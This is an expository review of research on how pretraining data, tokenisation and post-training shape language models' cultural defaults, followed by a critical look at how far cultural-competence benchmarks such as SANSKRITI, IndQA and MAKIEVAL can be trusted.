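Models that get a detail wrong in a story can often answer correctly when asked about it directly, so missing knowledge can't be the only cause of their errors. Training also determines which of several possible answers a model gives first. To study how, researchers count what the training text contains, compare versions of a model saved at different stages, or examine the numbers inside it. Only some researchers change one thing and measure the effect, which is the surest way to establish a cause.

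### How much text there is

Developers rarely publish their pretraining text, so researchers use public web collections as a substitute. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) uses mC4, a collection of web pages sorted by language, with 3.1 billion lines of English and 0.96 billion of Arabic. Many languages have far less text, as Madhusudan and colleagues noted when comparing Hindi with Assamese and Odia.

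Models tend to mention more countries when they answer in languages with more text online. Across the 24 languages of CROQ, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between a language's share of a large web archive and the number of countries that models mentioned in that language. This doesn't establish that more text causes more variety, because some languages with a lot of text, such as English, Spanish, French and Arabic, are also official languages in many countries, which would raise the count by itself.

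### Whole words and fragments

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser by merging letter sequences that often occur together, so common English words stay whole while words in less-used scripts break into several tokens. Madhusudan and colleagues attributed some of the gaps in the models' knowledge of regional India to this splitting, but there is little support for the idea in tests so far.

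Naous and Xu asked models to pick out the name of a place, person or dish from a passage in Arabic or English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 96 per cent of Western place names but 81 per cent of Arab ones. In English, it found about 99 per cent of both. For food, the gap in Arabic was under one percentage point.

Models had the most trouble with Arab names that the tokeniser kept whole, many of which are also ordinary words. The name of the dish *makloube*, for instance, also means "flipped", and a single token represents both meanings. Models were more accurate on names split into several tokens. Accuracy also fell for names that occurred more than a million times, so extra mentions don't always help.

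Naous and Xu compared existing words and models and did not retrain a model with a different tokeniser, but their English results are a useful check because the same names have no second meaning in English. The Tamil word *pongal*, which means both a festival and the rice dish people cook for it, might cause similar confusion, but the study covered only Arabic and English.

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, asked 18 models for the names of gods, first in English and then in languages such as Finnish, Hindi and Japanese. The difference between the English and non-English scores was unrelated to how finely the tokeniser split the language (a correlation of −0.004). Neither study included Assamese, Odia or Kannada, where splitting may harm performance more.

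### Tracing a dish to its documents

Researchers need a model with publicly searchable training text to trace an answer to its source. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B and its three-trillion-token training corpus, Dolma, in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They gave the model prompts about a neighbour's dinner and clothes, like those in *CULTURE-GEN*, and collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures. For every item in the completions, such as miso soup, they searched Dolma for documents that named both the item and the culture.

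A document also had to be largely about that culture. To measure this, the researchers compared mentions of the culture ($n_C$) with mentions of all other cultures ($n_{\text{other}}$):

$$d = \log_2 \frac{n_C}{n_{\text{other}}}$$

A page that names Japan six times and other countries three times scores 1. A page with a score of at least 0 counted if the culture and the item appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most that OLMo-7B can process at once. A page scoring between −1 and 0 counted only if the two appeared within two sentences of each other.

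For each culture, the researchers then calculated what share of the documents containing the item met these conditions. They called an item "memorised" for a culture if that share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the cultures whose completions included the item.

| Type of item | Example | Average share of food completions | Average share of clothing completions |
|---|---|---|---|
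| Generic, produced for more than half of all cultures | Chicken, T-shirt | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Memorised for another culture | A kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Broader version of a memorised item | "Robe" for kimono | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Memorised for this culture | Miso soup for Japan | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria had the most memorised foods, so the pattern doesn't simply favour the West. Some memorised items were not national emblems, such as business suits for Japan and Western-style bridal gowns for India.

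The statistical rule makes shared items look borrowed. In any set of numbers, at most about one in eight can be 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so a dish that the model produced for 20 cultures could count as memorised for at most two. Biryani counted as Indian, and was treated as a borrowing when the model gave it to Pakistanis, who also eat it. The 11 per cent for food therefore includes some correct answers.

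These results are correlations, since Li and colleagues didn't remove any documents and retrain the model. But they suggest that the text that matters is often written for outsiders, because a document counts only if it names the culture, and people writing for their own community seldom need to. A Japanese cook sharing a recipe with other Japanese cooks, for example, has no reason to call miso soup Japanese.

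Pages that attach a nationality to a dish are more likely to be written to explain it or sell it to outsiders. If the word "Japanese" in a prompt leads a model to draw mainly on such pages, that would help explain why models so often write as outsiders. None of these studies tests this explanation or measures how much of the text about a festival comes from people who celebrate it.

### What instruction tuning changes

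Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested when models begin to favour a few countries by putting CROQ's English questions to models saved at different stages of training. The OLMo models are the most informative because their developers released a version saved between instruction tuning and preference training. The scores below measure how evenly a model's references were spread, where 1 means it mentioned every country equally often.

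| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The largest change came with instruction tuning, when references to the United States and Japan increased sharply. The number of countries in the models' outputs also rose (from 102 to 151 for OLMo 2 7B), but most of the additional countries must have appeared rarely.

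The paper reports that evenness fell in every model it compared, but in its table Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.70 to 0.71. The usual formula for such scores also lowers a model's score when it names more countries. If the researchers used that formula, undoing this adjustment would make both Gemma models score as more even after training than before, though all the OLMo models would still become less even at instruction tuning.

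These comparisons show when the narrowing appears but don't explain where the preference comes from. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that it already exists after pretraining and that instruction tuning only reveals it. To test this with metaphors, they first trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 ordinary requests and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. For each of four test topics, the trained model then used one image more than any other, such as a river for time.

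Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each test topic. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1 to 12 per cent. A single strange example, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. They conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This is a little too strong, because the model learned a strange image for time once they repeated the example five to seven times.

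The two findings are compatible. CROQ's base models already mentioned the United States and Japan often, so instruction tuning could have amplified an existing ranking. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) provides experimental support from work on cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning rather than cultural defaults. It trained models on different sets of instructions and found that these biases depended mostly on pretraining. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with countries or festivals.

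Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models with their finished versions on LocQA. American bias rose in every model family, while bias between countries that share a language tended to fall. The rise in American bias correlated strongly with listing more answers (0.95), partly because a longer list is more likely to include the American answer by chance and the bias score isn't adjusted for length.

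### What preference training can do

Preference training pushes a model towards replies that earn a high score, or reward, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the ideal result of this process:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ before preference training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model begins 70 per cent of its accounts of Diwali with Rama's return before this training, and raters score this opening 0.1 points higher than the others. Training raises the share to 86 per cent if $\beta$ is 10 and to 99.7 per cent if $\beta$ is 50. A slight preference among raters can therefore remove nearly all the variety, even if every rater thinks the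 other openings are good.

More diverse raters might not prevent this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which examines human feedback in Malaysia, points out that disagreements between raters disappear when developers combine their judgements into a single score.

Dierking and colleagues directly tested the effect of one-sided training. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group, and trained models to prefer one side. With instruction tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which they had not seen in training. Two methods of preference training also produced the effect.

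The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when the researchers explicitly asked for it. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the request. Further training only on matching answers to requests restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default.

Dierking and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that later training can cause a default and make it harder to override. But they deliberately used a much more one-sided training signal than commercial developers do, and their questions were about values. If the result extends to festivals, a model trained heavily on one account of Diwali might have trouble giving the Bengali account even when a user asks for it.

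Ordinary preference training may affect a model's values less than instruction tuning does. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that instruction tuning largely sets these values and that widely used preference data barely change them, because the preferred and rejected replies express similar values. Preference data with an artificially widened difference did shift the model's values.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found more change in the later stages. Its measure of general bias in Olmo-3-7B rose from 35.8 per cent after instruction tuning to 46.2 per cent after preference training and 51.5 per cent after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. The direction of change can also vary between models. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), training after pretraining made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow cultural norms more, but made Llama and Qwen models give more weight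 to personal preference.

Training on data from a particular culture doesn't necessarily prevent narrowing either. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), such training brought models' answers closer to those of the target groups, but made the answers much less varied.

### Knowledge that needs a cue

When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange". When the question mentions Japan, it correctly answers "green". In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in seven models with questions that offered one American answer and one local answer. They asked each question in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with no other clue, then in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

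The models chose the local answer more often with the explicit cue than without it. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for the small model Aya 8B in Bengali. It was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B but 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Because the two conditions also differ in language, a model that reads Bengali poorly would have a wide gap even if it had no American default.

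A cue such as "I live in Turkey" sometimes gives the answer away. When Gemma 2 9B had to choose between an American city and a local one, it chose the local one 43 per cent of the time without the cue and every time with it. On questions from an existing test of cultural knowledge, the rate rose only from 75 to 86 per cent, which is a better estimate of how much knowledge the model had but did not use without the cue.

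Veselovsky and colleagues also changed the model's internal state directly. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the internal state. The model then converts the final state into probabilities for the next token. The researchers recorded the average state with and without the cue, then added the difference to the model's state while it answered questions without the cue.

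Adjusting the model with a difference calculated only from questions about people's names raised the share of local cities from 43 to 67 per cent. This experiment suggests that the model represents "local" in a fairly general way but doesn't always use it. On the cultural knowledge questions, the same adjustment raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

Veselovsky and colleagues found that explicit cultural cues made a model's stories more similar to one another and, according to a model judge, more stereotyped. They didn't ask people from those cultures to read the stories. The results suggest that naming a culture brings out the most typical things in the training text about it.

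### Gods' names inside the model

Chelombitko and colleagues looked for where knowledge of a tradition gets lost. They took 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, and identified the figure who fills each one in ten traditions, including the Greek, Norse, Finnish, Indian, Chinese and Japanese. They tested 18 models with about 1 billion to 35 billion parameters.

Each model read a sentence that gave a god's name and role but didn't mention the tradition. A simple classifier correctly identified the tradition from the model's internal state 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 60 per cent for a classifier that used only the spelling of the name. The models were right 67 per cent of the time when choosing a tradition's god from ten names, but only 26 per cent of the time when supplying the name themselves.

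The paper concludes that the models represent the traditions correctly and then lose the distinction while producing the answer. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, because the first two provide the right name and the third requires the model to recall it. A person might recognise Ukko as Finnish and still be unable to name Finland's sky god. The models' errors on the third task may likewise reflect a failure of recall rather than a problem in producing the answer.

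According to the paper's introduction, most wrong answers were refusals, vague replies or other figures from the right tradition. This doesn't fit its summary, which describes the models as replacing less familiar gods with those of dominant traditions. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its answers began with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time, so it rarely had a fixed substitute. Some answers marked wrong were defensible. For example, the answer key gives Thor as the supreme Norse sky god, although the paper acknowledges that the chief sky god is Odin.

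In the multiple-choice test, the models chose the Greek equivalent in 49 per cent of their errors about Roman gods. Even in that test, they were more accurate on Japanese gods (78 per cent) than on Roman ones (60 per cent).

In the study's one experiment on the models' internal states, the researchers replaced the state for one tradition's question with the state for another's and checked which god's name became more likely. The swap had the most effect in the last quarter of the layers, which they take as evidence that the loss happens late. But a state from a late layer already contains most of the answer, so swapping it in also brings in the answer. Veselovsky and colleagues saw this when they swapped states in late layers.

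For some traditions, scores depended on the language of the question. Scores for Greek gods were 24 percentage points higher in English than in modern Greek, and scores for Egyptian gods were 18 points higher in English than in Arabic. Scores for Chinese and Finnish gods were higher in Chinese and Finnish than in English, by 7 and 6 points. Chelombitko and colleagues link these differences to the language in which scholars and readers now discuss each mythology. This is plausible, but the advantages for Chinese and Finnish are small, and rewording the English questions about Mesopotamian gods made a difference of 4 points by itself.

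### Whether little-documented cultures are flattened more

*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Culturescope, a method for finding which cultures a model mixes up internally. The model first answers a question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday. The researchers then insert its internal state for the answer into a second prompt, which asks for a list of related things. For the answer "Zakynthos", the list included Santorini and Crete but also Istanbul. Finally, the researchers discard items that have little to do with the question.

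Their flattening score measures how far one culture's distinctive items also come up for another, which is different from presenting a varied practice as if it had one form. For each item, they compare the number of times it came up for a culture ($g$) with the number expected if it were equally common in all of them ($E$). The item's distinctiveness is

$$\chi = \frac{\max(0,\, g - E)^2}{E}$$

The score from culture A to culture B is the sum of A's $\chi$ values for all items that are also distinctive of B. Suppose 14 cultures have lists of equal length, and "dumplings" comes up 30 times for China, 10 times for South Korea and twice in total for the other 12. The expected count is 3 for each culture. The item then adds 243 to the score from China to South Korea and about 16 to the score from South Korea to China.

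In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, scores were high between some neighbours, such as from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan, but low for Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia. Yu and colleagues suggest that little-documented cultures seem less flattened because the models know too little about them, not because the models treat them more fairly.

The formula alone may produce this result. It adds up the shared items without dividing by the culture's total, so a culture with few distinctive items gets a low score even if it shares all of them. The score also doesn't distinguish confusion from real similarity, such as the fact that people in both China and Korea eat dumplings.

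A multiple-choice test in the same paper doesn't show less bias against these cultures either. One wrong option came from a country whose main language has a lot of text, and on average the three models chose it 1, 2 and 4 percentage points more often than the other wrong options. For little-documented cultures, the differences were 2, 1 and 4 points. The paper interprets this preference as Western dominance, but its group of well-documented countries includes Algeria, China and Iran.

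In Li and colleagues' tracing study, by contrast, the fewer documents there were about a culture's food, the more often the model attributed to it dishes memorised for other cultures (rank correlation −0.52). This measure has the opposite weakness, because it tends to assign a shared dish to the better-documented country and count it as borrowed in the neighbouring one.

The two studies therefore don't settle whether models confuse little-documented cultures with others more or less often. Both found that models produce fewer distinctive details about these cultures. OLMo-7B usually produced something generic instead. None of its food completions for Trinidad contained memorised dishes, compared with 42 per cent for Mexico.

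## Tests of cultural competence and how far to trust them

Researchers can trace a default through a model's training only if they can measure it. Most people outside the field see the result as a single figure, such as 87 per cent on Indian culture. Cultural competence is a model's ability to know, apply and adapt to the practices of different communities. A single percentage seldom measures all three, and which ones it measures depends on the task the model was given.

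| What the model does | What the score can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of several answers | Gaps in factual knowledge | Whether the model would mention the fact without a prompt |
| Writes an answer that a grader marks against a list of criteria | Omissions and wrong explanations | Anything the criteria leave out |
| Writes freely while a program counts dishes, books or songs | Repetition, vagueness and defaults | Whether the details are right |
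| Answers an opinion survey | Whose opinions the replies resemble | How the model describes a practice |

### Choosing from four answers

*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests language models' knowledge of every Indian state and territory with 21,853 multiple-choice questions. Forty people wrote the questions from sources such as Wikipedia, the Times of India and a travel site. Some questions ask which state or country a custom belongs to, and others ask what it is or what people associate with it.

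GPT-4o did best, scoring 87 per cent overall. It scored 96 per cent on general knowledge but 80 per cent on naming the right state. Models struggled with north-eastern states such as Sikkim and Tripura. These results are dated, since newer models have replaced all those tested.

One question asks whether "pandal", in the context of Durga Puja, means a food, a temporary structure for worship, a garment or a sacred text. A model that picks the structure recognises the word, but it might still leave pandals out when someone asks how Bengalis celebrate. The yoga questions in ParamBench had the same limit. The test with the pandal question had the most questions on tourism, festivals and history, and among the fewest on sport and nightlife, so it gave more weight to what a visitor to India would know.

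Some of the scores can't reflect knowledge alone. Random guessing among four options would get about 25 per cent, yet SmolLM-1.7B got 16 per cent. Gemma 2 2B got 81 per cent on naming the country but 20 per cent on general knowledge. With thousands of questions of each type, bad luck doesn't explain scores this far below 25 per cent. These small models probably had trouble with the question format.

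Two tests from 2024, BLEnD and CulturalBench, covered many countries. BLEnD asks short-answer and multiple-choice questions about everyday life. *CulturalBench* (2024) reports that BLEnD had 500 questions on five topics and that the best model, GPT-4, scored 85.5 per cent. CulturalBench had 1,696 questions on 17 topics. Five people checked each question, and the researchers filtered the questions by majority vote. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 61.4 per cent.

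A score on a test like CulturalBench depends heavily on how hard the question writers looked for failures, so these two figures don't show that o1 knew less than GPT-4. CulturalBench grew out of *CulturalTeaming* (2024), in which 45 people attended one-hour workshops and, with help from an AI system, tried to write questions that models would get wrong. They produced 252 questions about 34 cultures.

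Uzor and colleagues found that BLEnD includes the question "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?", although people there don't celebrate Thanksgiving. An answer that names a dish rests on a false assumption, but the benchmark may even score it as correct.

Newer tests are not always better. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) reports five models' scores for Indian cultural knowledge, ranging from 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 14B to 60 per cent for Sarvam-M, an Indian model. All the scores are multiples of ten, which suggests the test had only ten questions. If so, a model that answered six correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

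In the Igbo study, by contrast, two models were almost perfect in English, which leaves little room to tell better models apart. GPT-OSS 20B did badly for a reason unrelated to Igbo culture. The researchers had limited the length of its output, and it often used the whole allowance for internal reasoning, so about 60 per cent of its replies were empty and counted as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 97 per cent of the time.

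### Writing an answer for experts

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test that is much harder to pass by elimination. It has 2,278 questions on ten subjects, including food, everyday life, and religion and spirituality. The questions are in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. OpenAI recruited 261 Indian experts, including journalists, poets and a professor of temple architecture, to write the questions directly in those languages rather than translate them.

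For each question, the experts also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric, a list of things a reply should include or avoid, with points for each. A model judge decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

Suppose an expert asks why Bengalis light 14 lamps on the night before Kali Puja, and writes a rubric that gives five points for connecting the lamps with ancestral spirits, three for naming Bhoot Chaturdashi and two for not attributing the custom to Rama's return. A reply that meets the first two criteria but gives Rama's return as the reason scores 80 per cent. A rubric can therefore penalise a default explanation as well as a missing fact, but only if the expert anticipated that explanation.

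The Indian education site Adda247 reported the scores at the launch in November 2025. GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, came first with 34.9 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 34.3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash got just under 30 per cent, and Grok 4 and o3 each got a little over 28 per cent. Two older models did much worse, with GPT-4o getting about 20 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo about 12 per cent.

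Newer models have since replaced all seven, and no later scores seem to be public. OpenAI tried the draft questions on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed. GPT-5's score of 34.9 per cent therefore never measured how much it knew about India overall. If the experts had drafted 10,000 questions and the models had answered 7,000 of them well, OpenAI would have removed those 7,000 from the test.

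The selection also makes it harder to compare companies. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may put its own models at a disadvantage, because it did not screen out questions that Gemini or Grok found easy. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is also tiny. If scores on single questions had a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 2,278 questions would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, as large as the lead.

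Scores in the Igbo study depended heavily on the question format. The study used 59 questions both with and without answer options, in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two. With options, GPT-4o mini chose the right answer 87.0 per cent of the time. Without them, it wrote explanations, and a native-speaking linguist judged only 2.3 per cent of these fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97.2 per cent with options and 26.0 per cent without.

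Part of that large gap may come from strict marking. The linguist could give each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy, but judging by GPT-4o mini's average, only about 2 to 6 per cent of its answers got a 1 and nearly all the rest got 0. Short explanations of a proverb are rarely either perfect or worthless, so another rater might have given more partial credit. That would probably narrow the gap, but it seems unlikely to close it.

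### Counting dishes and books

Both of these formats require someone to write questions and answers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, avoided this by letting models write freely and analysing what they mentioned. In a typical request, a model had to write about 50 words on a person from China having dinner. The requests covered 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six topics: food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. Each model answered every request 500 times.

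GPT-4o-mini then picked out the relevant items, such as Peking duck, and a program matched them to Wikidata, a free database in which each item has one number across all languages. This lets the researchers compare a Chinese text with an Arabic one without translating either. They calculated four measures:

- **Granularity** is how specific the items are. "Kung Pao chicken" scores higher than "stir-fry".
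- **Diversity** is the number of different items.
- **Culture specificity** is the share of items that Wikidata links to the country in the request.
- **Culture consensus** is the overlap between the items that a model mentions in two languages.

The researchers calculate consensus by dividing the number of items that appear in both languages by the number that appear in either. Suppose a model's Chinese texts mention Peking duck, rice and dumplings, and its English texts mention Peking duck, rice, noodles and hotpot. Two of the five different items appear in both, so the consensus is 0.4. The larger models averaged only about 0.2, so people who ask in Hindi and in German may read about rather different foods.

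Diversity is the most useful measure for detecting flattening. When asked in English to write about an American reading a favourite book, one model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. No multiple-choice test would detect this, since the book is a good answer each time. On average, models mentioned slightly more items when writing in a country's own language (26.5 against 23.6 in other languages), but there were many exceptions.

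Naming a country raised specificity most when the request was in English. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that English brings out more of what the models know. Items may also be easier to find and match in English, because the matching program falls back on English labels when it finds none in the language of the text.

A high specificity score doesn't always mean a description is good. A model that put Peking duck in every description of a Chinese dinner would get full marks for specificity, and high consensus could mean that the model repeated the same cliché in every language. The counts also don't measure whether an item fits its context. Readers of the TALES stories objected to pakhala at a wedding in Odisha, but a program would record an Indian dish in an Indian story. And because Wikidata links items to countries, the method can't show whether "Indian" food comes mostly from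 Punjab.

### Asking a model for its opinions

Many researchers give models questions from surveys such as the World Values Survey and compare the answers with those of people in different countries. Several of the findings that models default to American views come from these tests, which measure values rather than how models describe festivals.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether a model's survey answers stay the same when only the layout changes. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 questions, each with four possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with a number instead of words.

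These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a small shift. Each step on a four-point scale is worth 0.33, so moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions is enough to produce it. The comparison is still fair, because a researcher who places a model near Japan or Brazil relies on differences of this size.

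In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. Earlier work had concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others, and they also found that it favoured some countries when it had to state a preference. When they added "no preference" as an option, which is the most defensible answer, GPT-4o chose it every time.

They also found that instructing a model to answer like people from a particular country worked badly. Even after they optimised the instructions, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another.

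Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate a model's position from the noise around it. They put ten survey questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one wording ten times. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

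Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers to the same question when it is repeated, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across different wordings of the question. Despite its name, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ measures how much the models' average answers differ from one another, not how much countries differ. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent).

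That share depends partly on how the two sources of noise are combined. If each is 0.6 and the signal is 1, adding them gives 1.2, which fails the test. If they are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.85 and passes. The ratio of noise to signal also rises when models agree. If all 12 gave nearly the same American answer, the signal would almost vanish, and the ratio would be high even though the American lean was obvious.

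The models still leaned Western. All ten that the researchers could place on a well-known map of cultural values, including models from China, landed in the half associated with self-expression. The other two refused to answer some of the questions, such as those on homosexuality or national pride. The models' exact positions were less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries on the map. It is therefore reasonable to believe that models' stated values lean Western, but not that they match those of a particular country, such as Sweden or Canada.

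### When a cultural test measures caution

Cultural competence also includes recognising that a belief is common in one country and unknown in another. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) tested this with SHADES, a dataset of 728 short statements. People had marked whether each one was a recognised stereotype in various places. For example, the claim that Mexicans are lazy is a familiar stereotype in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China.

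Researchers tested whether four models could identify which statements were recognised stereotypes in each of those three countries. The models labelled far too many statements as recognised. GPT-5.2, given instructions in English, correctly rejected only 13 per cent of the stereotypes that Americans don't recognise. It did worst of the four in seven of the nine combinations of country and language, but the researchers had switched off its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

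Surprisingly, when the question was about the United States, Mistral rejected fewer of the unfamiliar stereotypes with instructions in English (21 per cent) than in Dutch (28 per cent) or Chinese (42 per cent). Chinese is unlikely to give a model better access to what Americans think. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that safety training, which is strongest in English, makes models cautious about offensive statements. They also noticed that explanations in English were often generic, while those in Dutch took more account of the country.

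If they are right about safety training, the test partly measures how cautious a model is, and a developer could raise the score by making the model less cautious without teaching it anything about the countries. Scores also aren't comparable between countries, because more of the statements are recognised stereotypes in China, so a model that says yes too often makes fewer mistakes there.

### Four weaknesses that recur

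Many cultural tests accept only one answer to questions on which communities disagree. A question on what Diwali commemorates might list Rama's return, the defeat of the demon Narakasura, the liberation of Mahavira and the release of Guru Hargobind, each of which is correct for some community. Researchers often drop disputed questions, as Uzor and colleagues did when native speakers could not agree. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the questions most likely to reveal flattening. In the Igbo test, the correct option was the same for the states of Imo and Ebonyi, so telling a model which state it was in could hardly change its score.

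Using few annotators causes errors even when each one is honest and well informed. Suppose 60 per cent of a community give one answer and 40 per cent give another. If one person writes the answer key, it will contain the minority's answer 40 per cent of the time. This falls to about 32 per cent if five people vote and about 15 per cent if 25 do. TALES had one annotator per story, and the Igbo study had one person marking all 1,415 written answers.

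Model judges may share the bias they are supposed to detect. A judge trained mostly on northern accounts of Diwali could wrongly accept Rama's return as the reason a Tamil family celebrates Deepavali. In the Igbo study, Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the other models' answers. It agreed closely with the linguist on the quality of the language (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (below 0.12). Its scores for cultural accuracy were much higher than the linguist's.

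Some of that disagreement could be due to the linguist's strict grading rather than gaps in the judge's knowledge. Detailed criteria also make such gaps less of a risk, because checking whether a reply mentions ancestral spirits requires much less knowledge of Bengal than deciding whether the reply is accurate.

Finally, some marking schemes, such as the one in the Indian benchmark by Madhusudan and colleagues, penalise correct information that isn't in the key. If the key for a gift to new parents is "bangles", then "bangles, though some families give silver" loses half a mark. Conversely, if a rubric only awards points for what a reply includes, a model can earn more by listing as much as it can, so criteria about what to avoid are important.

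### What benchmarks are still good for

Defenders of these tests can argue that an imperfect measure is better than none, and the critics partly agree. Khan and colleagues write that their results do not make tests of cultural alignment fundamentally invalid, and that models' answers may be stable in some circumstances. One broad result, the Western lean that Nguyen and Ahmad replicated, held up under many wordings.

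Noise in single answers also matters less when researchers average many of them. If 30 wordings gave independent errors, the error in their average would be less than a fifth of the error in one answer. The errors aren't fully independent, because the wordings use only three tones, but averaging still helps. It doesn't reduce errors that all the wordings share, such as those caused by a survey that forces a choice.

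Tests of fact are also less sensitive than surveys of opinion to how a question is presented. A model has no stable answer to whether most people can be trusted, so the wording of the question may determine its response, whereas a question about the date of Deepavali in Chennai next year has the same correct answer whatever the order of the options. Order can still affect scores on factual tests. In the Igbo study, changing it significantly lowered the scores of four of the eight models, though knowledge clearly affected the scores too.

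A benchmark is best suited to comparing versions of one model, which is how OpenAI intends to use IndQA. If the answer key and the judge stay the same, their errors largely cancel out when a developer compares last year's score with this year's. A rise from 20 to 35 per cent then indicates real progress on those questions, unless they have leaked into the training data. It doesn't indicate that 35 per cent is a good score or that a rival model scoring 34 per cent is worse.

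### Designing better tests

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before an experiment, so they can't choose the layout that gives the most striking result. They also want others to try to overturn findings by varying the method. Nguyen and Ahmad ask for a margin of error around every position on a cultural map, and would leave out questions where noise exceeds signal. Uzor and colleagues want communities to supply the questions, and people rather than models to judge cultural accuracy.

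These proposals would make existing tests more reliable. Google researchers have made a broader proposal about what to test. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, divide "cultural intelligence" into sensing, scoping and fluency, and divide fluency into three further capabilities. The examples of failure in this table are new illustrations:

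| Capability | What a model has to do | How a reply could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural sensing | Notice that a request depends on culture | Plans a wedding menu without considering religious food rules |
| Cultural scoping | Work out which culture is relevant, or acknowledge that this is unclear | Gives a user in Chennai only the northern date for Diwali |
| Epistemic fidelity | Provide accurate and wide-ranging knowledge | States that Diwali falls on 8 November every year |
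| Representational richness | Preserve the variety within a culture | Tells only the story of Rama's return |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Suit the content and tone to the people involved | Explains what a puja is to someone who asks when to begin one |

The division is useful because a single percentage doesn't show which of these things went wrong. A model that gives the wrong date for Chennai may lack the right one, or may have it but fail to account for where the user lives. More facts would help only in the first case. Most multiple-choice tests name the culture in the question, so they don't test sensing or scoping. When users don't name their culture, the framework would have models acknowledge the ambiguity instead of defaulting to a Western answer.

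It clearly covers misstatements and flattening, which is a failure of representational richness. Romanticising fits less neatly, since a reply can be accurate, varied and polite and still make a festival sound holier than it is.

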